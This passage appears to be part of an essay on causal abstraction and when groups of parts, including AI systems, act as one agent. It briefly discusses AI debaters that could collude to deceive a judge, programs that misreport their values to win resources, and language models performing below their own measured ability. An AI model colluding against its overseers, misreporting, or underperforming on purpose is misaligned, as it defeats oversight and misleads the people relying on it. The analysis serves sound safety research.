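P_low[i] is the distribution of low-level outcomes after intervention i. The function τ translates low-level values into high-level ones, here by counting votes, and ω translates each low-level intervention into a high-level one. Both models contain the advertisements, so ω leaves interventions on them unchanged.

Whether a high-level model is faithful depends on which interventions are permitted. Beckers and Halpern point out that if an experimenter could force voter 3 to vote yes, it would be unclear which intervention in the high-level model should correspond to this, since the group's total still depends on the other 32 voters. They therefore permit only interventions on the advertisements. Rubenstein and colleagues likewise note that their examples of faithful models would stop being faithful if they permitted more interventions.

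The equation can also hold when ω matches interventions wrongly. Suppose two quantities always cancel unless someone intervenes, so their sum stays at zero. If someone fixes one of them at zero, the sum starts to vary. ω could then translate doing nothing as setting the sum to zero, and translate fixing the quantity as doing nothing. Rubenstein and colleagues construct a case like this in which the equation holds throughout. They exclude it by requiring ω to preserve order, which means that if one low-level intervention extends another, its translation must extend the other's translation too.

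Beckers and Halpern consider even this too permissive, because a convenient choice of probabilities or of ω can still hide important differences between two models. They propose a series of stricter definitions, and expect one called constructive abstraction to be the most useful. It sorts the low-level variables into separate groups and computes each high-level variable from one group. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats constructive abstraction as perhaps the standard case, with particular uses for AI models.

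Many everyday claims about groups would probably fail the test. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) describes four variables, where X₁ affects Y₁ and Y₂ affects X₂, and discusses how the average of the Xs relates to the average of the Ys. For example, a firm might have two branches, one where good morale raises sales and another where good sales raise morale. If management can change only morale in the first branch and sales in the second, each average seems to affect the other. If management could act only on the first branch, it would conclude that morale drives sales. So even the direction of causation at the firm's level depends on which actions are available.

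### Replacing several agents with one

Jørgensen and colleagues extend causal abstraction to models that contain agents. To compare a model of many agents with a model of one, a researcher chooses which low-level variables make up each high-level variable, how to translate their values, and how to translate changes to their mechanisms. She may leave some low-level variables out but cannot use any of them twice. The mechanisms include the agents' policies as well as rules such as how slippery the ice is. The high-level model must give the right distribution of outcomes both when nobody intervenes and under every intervention she can translate. Jørgensen and colleagues call the abstraction strong if every high-level setting also has a low-level change that produces it.

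When a game has several equilibria, the two models must agree on all of them. This condition is surprisingly demanding, as one of their examples shows. Suppose two rescuers without radios each choose between the north and south valleys and can only search effectively together. Both have the same payoffs: 1 for searching the north valley together, 2 for searching the south valley together, and 0 for splitting up.

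If both rescuers are in the north valley, neither gains by moving alone, so staying is a best response for each. The low-level model has two equilibria in which the rescuers make definite choices, one with both in the north and one with both in the south. A single agent controlling both rescuers would always send them south, so the one-agent model has only one equilibrium. The one-agent model is therefore not a valid abstraction, and the rescuers are not a collective agent under best response, although they share a goal. By contrast, the second algorithm of Kenton and colleagues merges agents with identical utilities into one.

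The result changes if each rescuer picks a valley as a first mover would, assuming that the other will respond to the choice. Each then goes south, and Jørgensen and colleagues show that the one-agent model becomes valid. If both valleys were worth 2, however, one rescuer might settle on north and the other on south, so the pair would also need a shared way of breaking ties.

### The actor-critic puzzle

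An actor-critic algorithm behaves as though it seeks reward, although neither of its two parts does. In the causal game, the actor's utility is the reward that the critic predicts for the actor's action, and the critic's utility increases as its error decreases.

Kenton and colleagues credit the puzzle to Christiano, who raised it in 2019 as an objection to analysing incentives with causal diagrams. The system steers both its surroundings and its reward. But in a natural-looking diagram, the critic is the only agent, the actor is an ordinary variable, and neither the surroundings nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's decision to the critic's utility. The standard analysis therefore wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence them. Kenton and colleagues replied that the correct detailed diagram has two agents. They also drew a coarser diagram with a single reward-seeking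 agent, but didn't prove that the two diagrams describe the same system.

Jørgensen and colleagues supply the proof for a system that makes one decision. Suppose a robot mouse can turn left or right and ends up in either the kitchen or the nest. It finds cheese with probability 0.8 in the kitchen and 0.1 in the nest. Turning left leads to the kitchen with probability 0.3, and turning right with probability 0.6. An accurate critic predicts

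left: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

right: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52

so the actor turns right. If someone swaps the corridors, the critic's two predictions change places and the actor turns left. The actor pays no direct attention to the corridors. If we kept the critic's old predictions in place, it would go on turning right.

In general, write r₁ and r₀ for the chances of reward in the kitchen and in the nest, and s_a for the chance that action a leads to the kitchen. The critic's best prediction for action a is

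q(a) = s_a r₁ + (1 − s_a) r₀

This is also the expected reward of action a, so when the actor picks the action with the highest q(a), it always picks the one with the highest expected reward. Substituting the formula into the actor's rule removes the critic and leaves a model with one agent, which chooses an action to maximise reward. The two models agree for every value of s and r, so the coarser one is a strong abstraction. Ohmura and colleagues used a similar substitution to remove a higher level from their equations, rather than one of the parts.

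However, the pair is a single agent only as long as the critic keeps up with changes. The one-agent model has no variable for the critic, so it cannot represent someone tampering with the critic or freezing it. After the corridors are swapped, a pair with a frozen critic turns right and finds cheese 31% of the time instead of 52%. A critic that is still learning would cause the same mistake for a while. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models describe systems that have settled, and that programs that learn from one another can cycle without ever settling.

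### When no agent can appear above

It would be useful to know in advance that a group cannot form an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove one result of this kind, which they number Proposition 16. A group of parts cannot be a non-trivial agent in a strong abstraction if two conditions hold:

- Each part's policy is the same in all circumstances.
- The high-level model doesn't blur the group's inputs, meaning that it never treats two different low-level inputs as the same.

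Because the abstraction is strong, some low-level change produces each set of high-level circumstances. The parts follow the same policies in all of these circumstances, so they respond to any given input with the same probabilities. Since no inputs have been merged, the group's policy also stays the same, and a policy that never varies can't belong to a non-trivial agent.

The argument fails when the high-level model merges distinct inputs. Suppose a toy mouse follows a fixed rule of always turning towards the smell of cheese. In one experiment the smell always comes from the left, and in another it always comes from the right. In a high-level model that records only that there was a smell, the mouse's policy is "turn left when there is a smell" in the first experiment and "turn right when there is a smell" in the second. The policy seems to have adapted, although the rule stayed the same.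 Proposition 16 therefore no longer rules out that the mouse is an agent, but it is one only if the changing policy is also a rational response to some utility.

If the abstraction isn't strong, the high-level model may include circumstances that no change to the parts can produce. We could then credit the group with clever behaviour in situations that can never occur.

The only other case the proposition does not cover is when the parts adapt, as the actor does when the critic's predictions change. Adaptive parts may form a collective agent, like the actor and critic, or fail to, like the rescuers.

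Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using results like this to check AI debate, a safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can spot mistakes. The method could fail if the debaters colluded. I doubt that Proposition 16 would offer much assurance against this. Two debaters with frozen weights could have learned to collude during training and would continue to do so. Their policies would never vary, so the proposition would correctly rule out that they form a non-trivial agent, but they would still deceive the judge. If the debaters can keep notes between debates, their policies may not even count as fixed.

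### Five countries as five agents

Exact abstractions are rare outside worked examples, so researchers also measure how far a high-level model deviates from the low-level one. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) developed this idea and showed that, for constructive abstractions, approximately matching the low-level model is equivalent to exactly matching a similar low-level model.

Jørgensen and colleagues use such an error to measure how well we can treat a country as one agent. They simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen has the utility

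U = a q − b q² − d Q²

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the world total. The numbers a, b and d differ from person to person. Citizens want some pollution, presumably for what it helps to produce, but dislike too much of it at home and in the world. The researchers intervene by lowering people's a by various amounts, as a tax or a publicity campaign might.

The high-level model replaces the citizens with five countries, each with a utility of the same form but with its own A, B and D. If we write α for A/B and δ for D/B, each country's best response is

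q = α/2 − δQ

When two countries both have α = 6 and δ = 0.25, each pollutes 2 units, for a total of 4. If a tax lowers the first country's α to 3, its pollution falls to 0.75. The second country responds to the reduced pollution by raising its own to 2.25.

The researchers estimated δ for each country from how its pollution varied with the world total when only other countries' citizens were taxed. For the random-dictator rule, they used an average of the citizens' own values to give the model a better chance. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into the five values of α, and tested the model on another 500. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels without intervention, averaged over draws for the random-dictator rule. Errors are mean absolute errors summed over the five countries.

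| Voting rule | How the country decides | Model error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | maximises citizens' total utility, with payments that make honest reports worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median voting | adopts the median citizen's preferred level | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | adopts the preferred level of one citizen drawn at random | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The model removes 95% of the baseline error under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule and 89% under median voting, but under a random dictator it does 9% worse than the baseline. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that treating countries as agents works well for the first two rules.

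The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves result was bound to be good because utilities of the form a q − b q² − d Q² sum to another utility of the same form. The high-level model is therefore exactly right, and the remaining error of 0.062 comes from the fitting. The median voting result is more informative because nobody could derive a matching utility in advance.

The random dictator's poor score shows that these countries have no stable goal that we could predict from the interventions, but it doesn't show that they are irrational. In any single run, each country does exactly what its dictator wants, and the dictator's utility has the assumed form, so the country behaves as a perfectly rational agent. But the dictator changes from run to run, and we can't tell from the taxes who it will be. The baseline errors under the other two rules suggest that the interventions shift pollution by only about 1.25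 in total, so most of the 4.645 probably comes from the random choice of dictator. Even a model with exactly the right probabilities would miss individual outcomes by a wide margin.

In other cases, a large error might only mean that a country's goal has a different form. Jørgensen and colleagues say there is no guarantee that any voting rule produces behaviour that fits their formula. For example, a country that wanted to keep its pollution just below its neighbour's could be strongly goal-directed and still fit the formula badly.

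A good fit also proves less than it seems to. We can rearrange the best-response formula to get

α = 2(q + δQ)

so for any pollution levels whatever, some values of α make them an equilibrium. Suppose two countries with δ = 0.25 pollute 1 and 5 units for no reason at all. Setting their α to 5 and 13 makes this look like rational behaviour. The network receives the interventions on all 1,000 citizens and can output any α, so in principle it could fit any rule that turns interventions into pollution, rational or not. This is another version of the triviality problem. It also explains why the random dictator stands out, since it is the only rule under which the interventions don't determine the outcome.

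A stricter test would let each country's α depend only on what happens to its own citizens. Taxing the first country would then have to raise the second country's pollution by the amount the formula predicts, from 2 to 2.25 in the example above. Jørgensen and colleagues use responses like this to estimate δ, but the published errors don't test them separately. They present the simulation only as an illustration of the method, and it is still a reasonable one.

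### Faithful models and stronger causes

Rubenstein and colleagues argue that when a high-level model is faithful, we can treat its variables as causes, not merely as summaries of the "truly" causal variables underneath. "Raising the temperature increases the pressure" is then a meaningful causal statement about a gas. On this view, the higher level is causal in the modest sense that an intervention described at that level has a definite effect.

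A higher level isn't necessarily causally stronger than its parts just because it is a faithful abstraction of them. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that every model is a faithful abstraction of itself, and so is a copy with the variables renamed, yet we wouldn't expect renaming to add causal strength.

A model can be faithful without showing causal emergence by Hoel's measures. Suppose a tray has two pairs of compartments, 1 and 2, and 3 and 4, and each shake moves a marble to the other compartment in its pair. Recording only which pair contains the marble gives a faithful model, since the marble never leaves its pair. But effective information falls from 2 bits to 1, and the newer score, CP, is 1 at both levels, so there is no causal emergence by either measure. Conversely, for the mouse that was either "free" or "trapped", merging nest and kitchen raised effective information but didn't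 give a faithful model.

The same holds for collective agents. The one-agent model of the actor and critic is simpler than the two-agent model and predicts the same actions. The proof doesn't show that the pair has more influence on the cheese than its two components combined.

### Behaviour or shared intentions

Many philosophers would object that none of this identifies a group acting together. Michael Bratman holds that when people paint a house together, each intends that they paint it together, through plans that fit with one another, and all of this is common knowledge among them. Raimo Tuomela distinguishes acting as a member of a group, for the group's reasons, from acting for private reasons that happen to coincide. According to Jørgensen and colleagues, most accounts of collective agency require more than predictable behaviour, such as members who keep track of one another's minds.

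Each approach can accept a group that the other rejects. The actor and critic pass the behavioural test without any intentions about each other, and a market might pass even though its buyers and sellers have opposing aims. Two rescuers who intend to search together may fail the test if each waits in the north valley because the other is there.

Christian List and Philip Pettit take a position in between. They hold that a group is an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it to act, and a capacity to act on both, even if its members don't share beliefs or desires. A company could meet these conditions through its accounts, strategy and board. Himmelreich (2015), in *Agency as difference-making*, is also permissive, and argues that groups and AI systems may be agents even in the sense that moral responsibility requires. He holds that responsibility for an action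 depends on causing it.

The behavioural approach seems better to me for predicting what a group will do. It applies to ant colonies and software, where shared intentions are doubtful or impossible to check, and other researchers can test its results. It is a weaker basis for blame or promises. If a member of the rescue team goes home early, the others can reasonably complain that she had agreed to stay, and the consistency equation does not represent that agreement.

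Shared intentions also matter for prediction, because a behavioural test covers only the interventions included in the model. Suppose two rescue teams respond identically to every change of weather and terrain in the model, but the members of one are committed to finding the climber together, while the members of the other each follow a private checklist. We can expect members of the first team to take over from a colleague who twists an ankle, even if the model doesn't include injuries, but we can't expect this of the second team. Shared intentions are one reason why a group of people may go on acting as one agent in new circumstances. Ants or reward-learning programs need some other mechanism to do the same.

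## How interacting parts come to act as one agent

Ants can act as one agent without agreeing on plans, because they succeed or fail as a colony. Most workers never reproduce, so their genes survive only if the colony raises new queens and males. A change in how workers forage or defend the nest therefore spreads if it helps the colony raise more of them. AI developers get a similar effect when they train several programs on one shared score. Other groups come to act as one agent by voting, bargaining, or passing signals so freely that the members hardly work as separate units.

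### Selecting and training parts together

Selection can favour parts that help their group even when each part would leave more offspring by not helping. Suppose two colonies of cells have ten members each. Helpers make something that benefits the whole colony, but making it reduces their own reproduction. Free riders get the benefit without making it. If x is the share of helpers in a colony, each helper leaves 5x offspring and each free rider leaves 5x + 1.

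| | Helpers before | Free riders before | Helpers after | Free riders after | Share of helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colony A | 8 | 2 | 32 | 10 | falls from 80% to 76% |
| Colony B | 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 | falls from 20% to 11% |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 34 | 26 | rises from 50% to 57% |

Helpers become a smaller share of each colony but a larger share of the whole population, because the colony with more helpers grows much faster. If the colonies just keep growing, free riders spread within each one until they take over, so the gain lasts only if something keeps renewing the differences between colonies. If every new colony grows from a single founder, for example, its members start out alike, and colonies of helpers compete with colonies of free riders. An animal's body also grows from a single cell, so free riders can arise in it only through later changes.

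In training, the parts change instead of dying out. This is quicker, but a shared score carries little information about each part's contribution. If ten parts each add the same amount of independent random variation to the score, each accounts for only 10% of it. Making all the parts identical doesn't help much. Riedl and Rosas point out that cloned parts can supply only redundant information, so a group needs complementary roles as well as a shared aim, although those roles make it more fragile if one part fails.

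Ånestrand traces how a goal forms in a very small learning system. The system has three on-off variables, which we can picture as a light, a button and a food pellet. When the light is off, pressing the button brings a pellet with probability r, and not pressing brings one with probability 0.5 − r. When the light is on, these probabilities are swapped. The learner starts by pressing half the time, whether the light is on or off. After each turn, it changes its probability of pressing in that light condition by 0.05, making what it just did more likely if a pellet came and less likely if none came. Once a probability reaches 0 or 1, it stays there.

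When r is 0.4, the learner almost always ends up pressing only when the light is off. When r is 0.1, it learns to press only when the light is on. Someone who assumes the learner wants pellets can predict this reversal without knowing about the steps of 0.05.

The learner may also affect the light. Suppose pressing always turns the light off for the next turn, and not pressing always turns it on, with r still at 0.4. Once the learner settles on always pressing when the light is off, the light stays off and the learner gets no more practice with the light on. If it first settles on not pressing when the light is on, the light stays on instead, so which half of the task it learns depends on chance. A firm can get stuck in a similar way if it drops a product and so never finds out that customers have started to want it.

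Ånestrand also describes how the actor and critic train each other when a task takes many steps. After each move, the algorithm calculates

δ = R + γv(S′) − v(S)

R is the reward for the move, v(S) and v(S′) are the critic's estimates of future reward before and after it, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a robot mouse gets no reward for entering a corridor, but the critic values the corridor at 0.5 and the mouse's previous position at 0.3. With γ = 1, δ is 0 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The actor then becomes more likely to enter the corridor, and the critic raises its estimate for the previous position. The two work together even though the actor pushes δ up and the critic pushes it towards zero. Because the critic keeps updating its estimates, the actor gets credit only for doing better than before. Trained this way, the pair comes to behave like a single reward-seeker.

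This account covers only systems that settle, and Ånestrand gives no method for telling whether a particular system will settle. Some processes also settle without pursuing anything, such as a program whose numbers reach the same values whatever happens around it. When two learners interact, one may settle while the other keeps changing. Ånestrand would then treat the one that keeps changing as part of the other's environment, so the same starting point can lead to different numbers of agents.

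### Reaching a group view by vote

People can also form a group agent on purpose, by adopting a rule that combines their separate opinions into one. Majority voting is an obvious choice, but it can give the group inconsistent opinions even when every member's opinions are consistent. Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Suppose three rescuers agree that they should cross a slope if it is safe and the weather will hold, and not otherwise.

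| | Is the slope safe? | Will the weather hold? | Should the team cross? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cleo | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

By majority vote, the team accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the missing climber's family asked why the team was staying put, it could not justify the decision from its official views. To be consistent, the team must either cross, which two members oppose, or reject a premise that two members accept. Either way, it will hold at least one view that most of its members don't.

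This contradiction isn't rare. If each member is equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of opinion about slope and weather, and members decide independently, it arises in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9%. In very large groups, the figure approaches 25%.

Changing the voting rule can't remove the problem entirely. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

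- It works for every combination of consistent opinions that the members might hold.
- It gives every member the same influence.
- It settles every question in the same way, using only the members' opinions on that question.
- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of views.

Groups commonly drop the requirement to settle every question the same way. The rescuers could vote on the slope and the weather, then derive the decision from the results. The team would then cross and have reasons for crossing, although Ben and Cleo disagree with the decision. Or they could vote only on whether to cross. The team would then stay, and it would have no view about the slope or the weather to use the next day.

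List and Pettit take the dilemma as evidence that a group can have a mind of its own, because its view on a question may not match its members' views. This supports treating the group as an agent with its own beliefs, but it doesn't show that the group is a cause over and above its members, since anyone with the three ballots and the rule could work out what the team will do.

Deriving the decision from the premises also gives members a reason to lie. If Ben is determined not to cross, he can vote that the slope is unsafe. The team then decides by two votes to one that the slope is unsafe and stays where it is, but it now has a false belief about the slope, which may cause mistakes later. The team also needs Ben and Cleo to carry out a decision that both voted against. Even honest votes don't guarantee a stable goal. In the pollution simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues, countries that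 followed their median voter were far easier to model as single agents than countries that followed a randomly chosen citizen.

### Bargaining between parts with different goals

Ann, Ben and Cleo disagree about the facts but all want to find the climber. When the parts of a group want different things, the simplest way to give the whole a goal is to add up their goals. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if the parts and the whole all maximise expected utility, and the whole never goes against a unanimous preference of its parts, then the whole's utility must be a weighted sum of the parts' utilities.

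Maximizing a weighted sum can leave some parts with little or nothing. Suppose two programs with equal weights share ten hours of computing time a day, and each hour is worth 1.1 to the first and 1 to the second. An equal split is worth 10.5 in total, but giving the first program all ten hours and the second none is worth 11. The second program could get all ten hours by falsely reporting that each is worth 1.2 to it.

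The all-or-nothing rule looks better if the program with the more valuable work changes from day to day. If a coin toss decides each day which program values an hour at 1.1 and which values it at 1, each gets 5.5 a day on average, compared with 5.25 under an equal split. Both therefore have reason to accept the rule in advance. But the deal depends on both programs reporting their values honestly, and on the day's loser not backing out once it knows it has lost.

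In *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo treats these problems as signs that the weighted sum is the wrong model of a composite agent, though its defenders can treat them as practical details. He wants a theory in which an agent is a coalition of parts with their own goals, and the way it makes decisions gives the parts reason to cooperate. He also wants the theory to be scale-free, meaning that the same principles apply to the drives in one mind, the people in a company and the countries in an alliance. The theory has to include conflict from the start, because the main obstacle to one goal is often another goal.

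A fair coalition may not behave like a single maximiser. Suppose only one of the two programs can run, and the coalition prefers tossing a coin to picking one. An agent that maximises expected utility can't rank the toss above both results, because the toss is worth the average of the two. The economist Peter Diamond raised this kind of objection to Harsanyi's argument in 1967. The coalition can still be described as a maximiser if its utility depends on how it reached its decision as well as on which program ran. But anyone who tested only the final outcomes would wrongly conclude that the coalition wasn't acting as one agent.

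In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit looks for a theory of agents made of other agents, and sets three requirements for its mathematics. First, the whole and the parts should be the same type of object. A model in which agents vote and produce a contract isn't enough, because a contract isn't an agent. Second, the objects should have something like beliefs and goals. Third, the theory should be able to describe real situations, such as a company that tries to make its employees more loyal, or a whole that gains agency at its parts' expense.

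Kulveit compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moral philosophers each understood part of it but had no common mathematics. He eventually wants to define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. For example, some people suppress many of their desires, while others find arrangements that accommodate most of them. Kulveit thinks an AI system may face a similar choice if training leaves it with one part that tracks helpfulness and another that tracks harmlessness.

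Existing theories meet some of these requirements. The causal games of Jørgensen and colleagues have agents at both levels, but the one-agent model replaces the detailed one, so neither model can show a company and its employees acting on each other. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are scale-free, but Kulveit finds them better suited to actions than to beliefs or goals. He is more hopeful about active inference, a theory of action related to Friston's free energy principle, because it expresses everything as beliefs and lets prediction and control run in both directions between levels. From Ngo's point of view, it lacks a way to represent bargaining or strategic competition among several goals inside one agent.

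A reviewer of Kulveit's post suggested a deliberately simple model of when a group has a collective intention. A choice counts as intended if it would be the single best choice given some goal and some belief about how the rest of the world will respond. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both choose to toss. Each may have intended this, because tossing is best for a player who wants the two results to match and expects the other to foresee and counter any definite choice.

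The pair can't have intended it, though. Two tosses produce each of the four possible results a quarter of the time, so they are worth the average of the four, and choosing the best result directly would be at least as good. If both players choose heads, the pair passes the test, because that is the best choice for a pair that wants two heads. But two strangers who both choose heads out of habit also pass. The model can exclude some groups, but it accepts far too many of the others.

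Neither Kulveit nor Ngo has a finished theory. Kulveit says he has no satisfactory answer to what makes a group a higher-level agent, and in practice he asks whether treating it as one helps predict its behavior. Ngo's account assumes that the parts are somewhat aware of their situation, which he finds plausible for parts as large as a broad worldview and less plausible for smaller ones. It also assumes that bargaining between goals can influence how those goals develop. Both assumptions fit a company better than a body. Liver cells can't keep promises, so bargaining is unlikely to explain how they work together.

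### Cells that share signals

Gap junctions join neighbouring cells in many tissues. These tiny channels let electrical current and small molecules pass directly from one cell into the next. The biologist Michael Levin argues that this blurs the line between the cells. A cell can learn about its neighbour from a signal that arrives from outside, but it can't distinguish a signal that comes through a gap junction from one it produced itself. A cell also can't easily exploit its neighbour if whatever happens to the neighbour soon happens to it too. Linked cells can respond to conditions far beyond the reach of any one of them.

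Levin's laboratory has found that tissues can correct large errors in their shape. Tadpoles that start with eyes, jaws or nostrils in the wrong places often develop fairly normal faces, because the misplaced parts move along unusual routes until the face is roughly right. Unlike the ring of cells with its parity, the face returns to a particular state after a disturbance.

In other experiments, the laboratory cut up flatworms and briefly blocked the gap junctions between their cells. Some pieces grew into worms with a head at each end. When the researchers cut these worms again weeks later, in plain water, the pieces again grew into two-headed worms, although nobody had edited their genes. The treatment had apparently changed the shape that the tissue rebuilds. Calling that shape a goal helps predict what a cut worm will do, but a biologist could also describe it as one of two stable patterns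 of chemical and electrical activity.

*The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin used a measure of emergence to track how simulated gene networks react to learning. The measure adds the two effects that Rosas and colleagues call downward causation and causal decoupling. A gene network inside one cell is very different from a tissue, but the same measure could in principle be applied to a group of cells as they become connected.

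Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, drew on Levin's ideas to work out when cells can share a goal. He represents a cell's job as a set of situations and the responses that would be correct in them. A policy is a constraint on the cell's responses, and it is correct if it permits all the correct responses and no others. Two cells can act as one if some policy is correct for both:

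Π_pair = Π₁ ∩ Π₂

Here Π₁ and Π₂ are the sets of policies that are correct for the first and second cells. If Π₁ contains policies a, b and c, and Π₂ contains b, c and d, the two cells can share b or c.

Bennett calls a policy weaker if it permits more behaviour, and he argues that weak policies are easier to share. Suppose there are n possible responses that a cell's present job never calls for, and its policy permits k of them. If all jobs are equally likely, the probability that the policy will also be correct for a larger job that includes the present one is

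2^k / 2^n

With four such responses, a policy that permits three of them has a probability of 1/2, while one that permits a single response has 1/8. Bennett reports that in earlier experiments, a program that preferred weaker policies outperformed one that preferred simpler policies by 110% to 500%. The proof depends heavily on all jobs being equally likely, and there is little reason to expect this of the jobs cells face in a body.

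Bennett then stacks these groups in layers, from cells to organs to organisms. Each layer builds its behaviour from what the policy of the layer below permits, so if cells commit to very narrow policies, the organ has fewer ways to respond to anything new. Bennett proves that more adaptability at a higher level requires weaker policies at the level below. He therefore recommends delegating control to the lower levels, as in a swarm, so that the whole can keep working when it loses some of its parts. Computers, by contrast, usually run programs on a fixed layer of hardware and software that doesn't adapt to them.

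The arrangement fails when the constraints become so tight that the cells have no policy in common. For example, conditions may change so that only policy a works for the first cell, while the second still needs b, c or d. A larger group can then carry on only by shedding the cells that no longer fit. Those cells can follow any policy that suits them, including one that harms the others. Bennett compares this to cancer, in which cells cut off from their tissue's signals return to more primitive behaviour and pursue their own growth.

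Bennett describes his results as purely theoretical, and the comparison with cancer is an analogy rather than a finding about tumours. His condition establishes only whether a shared policy exists, and the parts still have to find it. Radios would have got the two rescuers out of the north valley, and gap junctions may do a similar job for cells. Competition between whole animals shaped those channels over many generations, and signals passing through them help keep the cells working together from hour to hour.

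## What has been measured inside single AI models

Researchers studying a language model first have to decide what the candidate agent is, whereas a worm's body is easy to pick out before studying what its cells do together. Suppose a travel company runs one model in a thousand chats at once. In each chat, the model plays a cheerful assistant called Robin, keeps notes about the customer and uses a program that books flights. If there is an agent here, it could be the trained weights, a single chat, Robin, or the model together with its notes and booking program.

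### Which part could be the agent

Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* that language model agents lack a stable identity. They say an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, remain the same agent within and across sessions, and not contradict itself. Language models make this difficult. A model stores nothing between calls, so any memory has to be supplied again as text. It picks its words partly at random, and a small change in a question can change the answer a lot. Statements about the agent ("you are Robin") and about its world ("the airport is closed") both reach the model as text, so there is no fixed line between the two.

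Notes and tools help define an agent's boundary, but Perrier and Bennett don't think they settle it. Two agents can run on one model with partly overlapping notes, and one agent can switch between sets of notes.

Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem for the formal tests than randomness or the lack of memory, because a goal that changes whenever somebody rephrases a request is a poor guide to what the system will do next. Randomness is manageable, since the mouse that headed for the cheese in 80% of runs was still measurably goal-directed. The lack of memory stops being a problem if we count the notes as part of the system.

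| Candidate | What changes while it runs | What the formal tests can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | nothing | find no adaptation during use, though the training process may count as an agent |
| One chat | the text so far and the model's internal activity | measure its boundary, its synergy and its pursuit of a goal until the chat ends |
| A persona such as Robin | a pattern in that activity | treat it as a macro variable, once someone has a rule for reading it from the activity |
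| Model with notes and tools | all of the above, plus the notes | also test whether it adapts from one chat to the next |

Researchers can therefore use any of several answers in the tests, as long as they choose one and keep to it. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) face a similar choice in *Where is the Mind?* when they ask which part of a language model could be a mind. One of their candidates is the "virtual instance", roughly one model's side of one conversation. Another is the stretch of an instance in which the model keeps the same persona, and a third is the group of all such stretches across a model's conversations. As *This Is So Claude!* (2026) explains, if the company replaced its model halfway through a chat, the virtual instance would end even though the customer saw the same Robin.

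*Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) tried to measure identity directly. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a profile with a name and a role and ran five small experiments. Identifiability, the share of fresh copies whose self-description matched the expected one, was 0 in all five. Consistency was perfect in four experiments but 0 in the one designed to challenge it with reworded questions.

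I would treat these scores as a first attempt. Perrier and Bennett acknowledge that their matching rule was strict. Their persistence score divides each change in self-description by the largest change in the same set of sessions, so an agent that drifts steadily over three sessions scores about 0.5 whether the drift is slight or large. Agents also sometimes planned well despite poor identity scores. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) sets a broader test of whether an agent can recite its assigned identity, acts on it, and keeps it through authorised changes.

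*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) examines whether a model behaves differently when it takes "I" to mean its weights, its current instance, its model family, its goal or its preferences. Such an experiment can show whether a self-description affects behaviour, but not whether the description is accurate, because a model could act on a mistaken view of what it is.

### Failing at a task and not trying

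A language model that builds a poor tower of blocks may be unable to do better, or it may not have used the ability it has. Maximum entropy goal-directedness doesn't separate the two, because it measures only how well a goal predicts the behaviour. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate them by comparing a model with its own best:

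GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. Picking two at random gives 16 cm on average. One model estimates heights well enough to average 17.6 cm but actually averages 16.8 cm, so its GD is 0.8/1.6 = 0.5. Another also averages 16.8 cm, but its estimates are too rough for it to do better, so its GD is 1.

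To find out what a model could achieve, the researchers first tested each necessary ability by itself. For the tower, they asked the model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks it believes are tallest. The other tasks work similarly:

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
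|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | build the tallest two-block tower after measuring the blocks | estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | split blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and execute | work out that split and build it, despite random errors and distracting text | the same three, plus building |
| Combined | do all of this without knowing the heights at the start | all five |

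In March and April 2025, researchers ran three Gemini models from Google, three GPT models from OpenAI and two Claude models from Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Several models reached full goal-directedness on cognitive effort. None clearly did so on information gathering or the combined task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that their shortfall could be due to chance.

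The models' usual fault was measuring too few times. Each reading was noisy, with a typical error of 1 cm for a 10 cm block, and averaging nine readings would cut that to about 0.33 cm. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then started building without doing so.

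GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. Longer conversations don't fully explain such shortfalls, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in one long conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but the model still performed well below its own ability.

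The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. But the method assumes that a model tries harder on the small tests. A model that took only one reading every time would appear to have little ability and would get the maximum score for using it. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that skips measurements may be pursuing brevity instead, because its developers may have trained it to give short answers.

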